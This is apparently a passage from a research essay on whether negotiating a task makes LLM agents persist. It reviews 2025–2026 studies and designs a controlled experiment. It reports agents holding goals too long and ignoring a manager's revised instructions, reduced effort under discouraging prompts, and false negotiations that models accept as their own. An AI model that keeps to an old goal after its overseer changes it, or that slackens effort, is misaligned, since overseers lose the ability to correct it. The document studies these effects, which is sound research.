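The most recent evidence comes from Xiao and Yu (2026), who had agents answer questions by searching a small set of invented documents in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. Before an agent started, they filled its context with either ten search steps that had led nowhere or an unrelated record of the same shape and length. They then recorded whether the agent switched to a productive line of search within 12 tool calls. The dead ends reduced switching by 63.5 points in Qwen3-Next and by 4 to 17 points in seven other models. MiniMax M2.5 was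 unaffected.

In a further comparison, Xiao and Yu described identical earlier work either as the agent's own or as someone else's. They found no difference in switching between the two descriptions in any of the ten models they tested, although what had happened in the earlier work did affect switching. An effect of ownership may have been hard to detect, because most models switched in over 80% of runs even after their dead ends.

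Xiao and Yu's result conflicts with what Kumaran and colleagues found for Gemma. The age and size of the models may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that Gemma was holding to its own answer, which could still be right, whereas the models in Xiao and Yu's study were continuing a search that had found nothing, which is itself a reason to try something else. An agreed task is more like an answer, so Xiao and Yu's result doesn't rule out that helping to set a task makes an agent hold to it longer, but it does make it risky to assume this of current agents.

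### What models report about their motivation

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks. The models gave low scores to chores such as counting to a billion and higher scores to explaining code. The scores were fairly stable when the researchers asked again, and they correlated moderately (0.33 to 0.41) with another model's ratings of the finished work. A task being easy or familiar could raise both ratings, so the correlation doesn't show that motivation improved the work.

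The researchers also added a message of a sentence or two before the task. Discouraging messages clearly reduced effort, the quality of the work and the length of the answers. Encouraging ones raised reported motivation but had mixed effects on the work. One discouraging message read "there is no point in trying hard". A model could follow that instruction and put in less effort without losing motivation, so the larger effect of discouragement may be ordinary instruction-following.

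When the models had to pick one of two tasks, they tended to pick the one they had rated higher in a separate session. Nahum and colleagues stopped each run before the model did the task, so they could not compare work on a chosen task with work on the same task when it was assigned. They could add this comparison fairly easily by letting the model finish each task it picked and assigning the same task to a second copy. That would still cover only single answers, so it would not show whether choosing a task makes a model persist over a long job.

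### Why a simple comparison would mislead

Suppose agents that had discussed a sales report with the manager kept it to May, June and July in 80% of runs, while agents given one line of instructions did so in 65%. The discussion could have helped in at least five ways.

- The agent learned more. It may know that the board uses fiscal quarters, which gives it a reason to ignore the old calendar reports.
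- The word "fiscal" appeared several times, in the question, the answer and the confirmation.
- The last mention came just before the work started. Position alone can help, since Liu and colleagues raised coding agents' success by repeating an assigned plan every few steps.
- The agent wrote "I'll cover May to July" itself, and a model tends to continue in line with its own text.
- The agent had a say in the task.

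Only the last is an effect of participation itself. In people, psychologists can look for it in a feeling of commitment that lasts after the meeting. But unless the developer trains a language model further or saves something to a memory file, having a choice can affect the model's later work only through words in its context that show it had one.

If a new session begins with the sentence "You and the manager agreed on this task," that sentence will have the same effect whether it is true or false, because the model receives the same text either way.

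### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could begin with a real negotiation. A simulated manager wants a report on the second fiscal quarter and decides which months it covers, but doesn't mind whether sales are grouped by region or by product, so the agent has to choose. This step needs care because agents often decide very little, and one could go through the whole negotiation without contributing anything. In logs of academic writing, Kim and colleagues found that the AI created 33% of the requirements in ordinary chats but only 5% when it worked as an autonomous agent.

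Someone then writes the outcome as a final specification, such as "Report sales for May to July, grouped by region." Other copies of the agent receive the same specification, word for word, as the last message before they start. If the agent picked the easier grouping, the other copies get it too.

Exact wording matters because some models are sensitive to how forcefully a rule is worded. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that Grok and DeepSeek models followed rules much less often when the wording was weaker than a command, while GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 mostly followed them regardless. If the negotiated version ended with "let's go with fiscal months" and the assigned one said "you must use fiscal months", the experiment would partly measure the effect of the word "must" instead of the effect of negotiating.

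The versions would differ only in what comes before the specification.

| Version | What the agent sees first |
|---|---|
| Assigned | Nothing |
| Assigned with reasons | One message with every fact and reason from the negotiation |
| Negotiated | Its own negotiation with the manager |
| Falsely presented as negotiated | A negotiation by a different model, laid out as if this agent had taken part |
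| Negotiated, then moved | Nothing, because the agent starts again in a fresh context |
| Reported | The original negotiation, pasted in as a record of the manager's talk with another agent |
| Restated | The manager's decisions and reasons as orders, each of which the agent repeats in its own words |

The last two aren't strictly necessary, but without them the experiment couldn't separate the effects of repetition, choice and the agent's own voice. A further control could fill the context with unrelated conversation of the same length. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) shows why this is useful. In its tests, agents told to commit to a strategy behaved less variably than agents given filler text of equal length, but the reduction wasn't statistically reliable relative to agents given no added text. The paper found no evidence that commitment improved accuracy.

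A model may well accept another model's words as its own if the layout presents them that way. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o favored the rival model Gemini over itself when prompts gave it a false identity. But *Self-Attribution Bias* found that models were much less lenient toward actions they hadn't really produced, so an agent might still behave differently after words it didn't write.

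### Measuring persistence under pressure

The agents would then do the work under conditions that tempt them away from it. The July ledger could be hard to read, the folder could be full of calendar-quarter reports, or a colleague with no authority over the report could complain that everyone else uses calendar quarters. Each kind of pressure needs its own set of runs, because a second test in the same run would partly measure the effect of the first. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, agents that had resisted strong pressure once were firmer the next time.

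A program can check which months the figures cover and how the report groups them. The researchers could also count how many of the necessary steps an agent finishes before it stops. For that count, they should turn off anything in the harness that pushes an agent to keep working, or an agent that gave up could look as persistent as one that didn't. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) describes a harness with three such features: a standing instruction to complete the work, a sentence such as "don't stop until it's fully done", and up to six automatic messages that send an agent back to work.

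At the end, the researchers could ask each agent to name the goal it had been following, to check whether it still knew the task. Arike and colleagues did this in their trading simulation and found that agents that had drifted further generally named a changed goal more often.

The experiment would need many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in persistence from 60% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

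(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353 runs.

Seven versions would take about 2,500 runs for one model and one kind of pressure. Huang and colleagues ran eight times as many for AM-Bench, so this number is manageable.

### What each pattern of results would mean

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All versions do equally well | Taking part adds nothing to a good specification |
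| Assigned with reasons does as well as negotiated, and both beat assigned | The extra facts and reasons |
| Reported does as well as negotiated, and both beat assigned with reasons | Repetition, or the form of a dialogue |
| Restated does as well as negotiated, and both beat reported | The agent's own voice |
| Negotiated beats restated | Choice, or something else in the back-and-forth |
| Assigned beats negotiated | Leftover guesses from the conversation get in the way |

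The grouping of the sales figures would help with the ambiguous fifth row. The agent chose the grouping, but the manager chose the months. If choice itself matters, negotiation should do more to keep the agent to the grouping than to the months. If it helps equally with both, the discussion probably helped in some more general way.

If agents did as well after the false negotiation as after the real one, the appearance of having taken part would be enough to produce the benefit. A developer could then fabricate an exchange instead of asking the user questions, though the specification would lack whatever the user's answers would have added. If agents did worse after the false negotiation, the agent's own wording or reasoning would probably contribute to the benefit.

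The version in a fresh context should match the assigned one, apart from chance, because the two agents receive identical text. A clear difference would mean that information leaked from the first session, such as through a saved note. If the negotiated version did better than both, its benefit would depend on keeping the conversation. A harness that summarizes old messages could then erase the benefit in long tasks, where persistence matters most. The researchers could test whether adding "You agreed to this with the manager" to the fresh context restores any of the benefit.

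The earlier findings on assigned goals and on ownership suggest that reasons and restatement would explain most of any advantage.

 

### When holding on becomes a fault

An agent that persists more firmly could also be slower to respond when the manager messages it to switch the report to calendar quarters. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) defines persistence as keeping a goal's priority until completion, revision or expiry, and recording each revision as the new commitment. By this definition, an agent that continues with fiscal months after the manager's message has failed at persistence.

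Some models already keep their goals too long. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a game in which players could drop their current goal for a better one. GPT-5 stayed with its goal longer than people did and completed slightly fewer goals, an average of 36.7 compared with 38.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched goals in only 10 of 40 games, once in each. Gemini 2.5 Pro switched a little more readily than people did. A method that usefully increases one model's persistence could therefore make another model keep a goal when it should switch.

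The experiment therefore needs a second test, in which the manager changes the task. Suppose one agent keeps to the agreed months in 90% of runs when a colleague complains, and in 10% of runs after the manager has changed them. For a second agent, the figures are 98% and 40%. The second agent looks better if researchers test only the complaint. Subtracting each agent's rate after the manager's change from its rate after the complaint gives 80 points for the first agent and 58 for the second, which is a fairer measure of whether an agent keeps to the task when it should.

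A third test could make the task impossible, for instance by removing the July ledger. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes two faults in coding agents that meet such obstacles. An over-persistent agent keeps trying after it has enough evidence that it can't get past the obstacle, while one that hands over prematurely stops before it has that evidence or gives up on a problem it could have solved. If negotiation made premature handovers rarer but over-persistence more common, a count of finished tasks could hide the change.

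An agent that misses the manager's message may have lost track of the current plan rather than become attached to the old one. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), users cancelled and repeated steps of an assigned plan as the work went on. Two open models failed to track these changes when they received the plan's state only as text, and extra reasoning at each turn fixed this only for a frontier model. These agents had no say in the plan, so any experiment on participation should also measure missed changes when the plan is assigned.

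Whether extra firmness is worthwhile depends on how often users change their minds. Suppose, using invented rates, that colleagues wrongly press for calendar months in 30 of 100 tasks. An agent that was assigned its task gives in 20% of the time, making 6 errors, while one that negotiated its task gives in 5% of the time, making 1.5. But the assigned agent misses only 5% of the manager's real changes, and the negotiating agent misses 30%. If the manager changes 10 of the other tasks, the assigned agent makes 6.5 errors in total and the negotiating agent makes 4.5. If the manager changes 25, the totals are 7.25 and 9. The totals are equal at 18 changes, so negotiation reduces errors below that number and increases them above it.

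A developer might be able to keep the benefit and reduce the harm by handling a change to the task like the original agreement. The agent would restate the new task and the manager's reason for the change, and the harness would replace the old specification. If an agent holds to a task because its own words are in the context, its most recent words would then specify calendar months.
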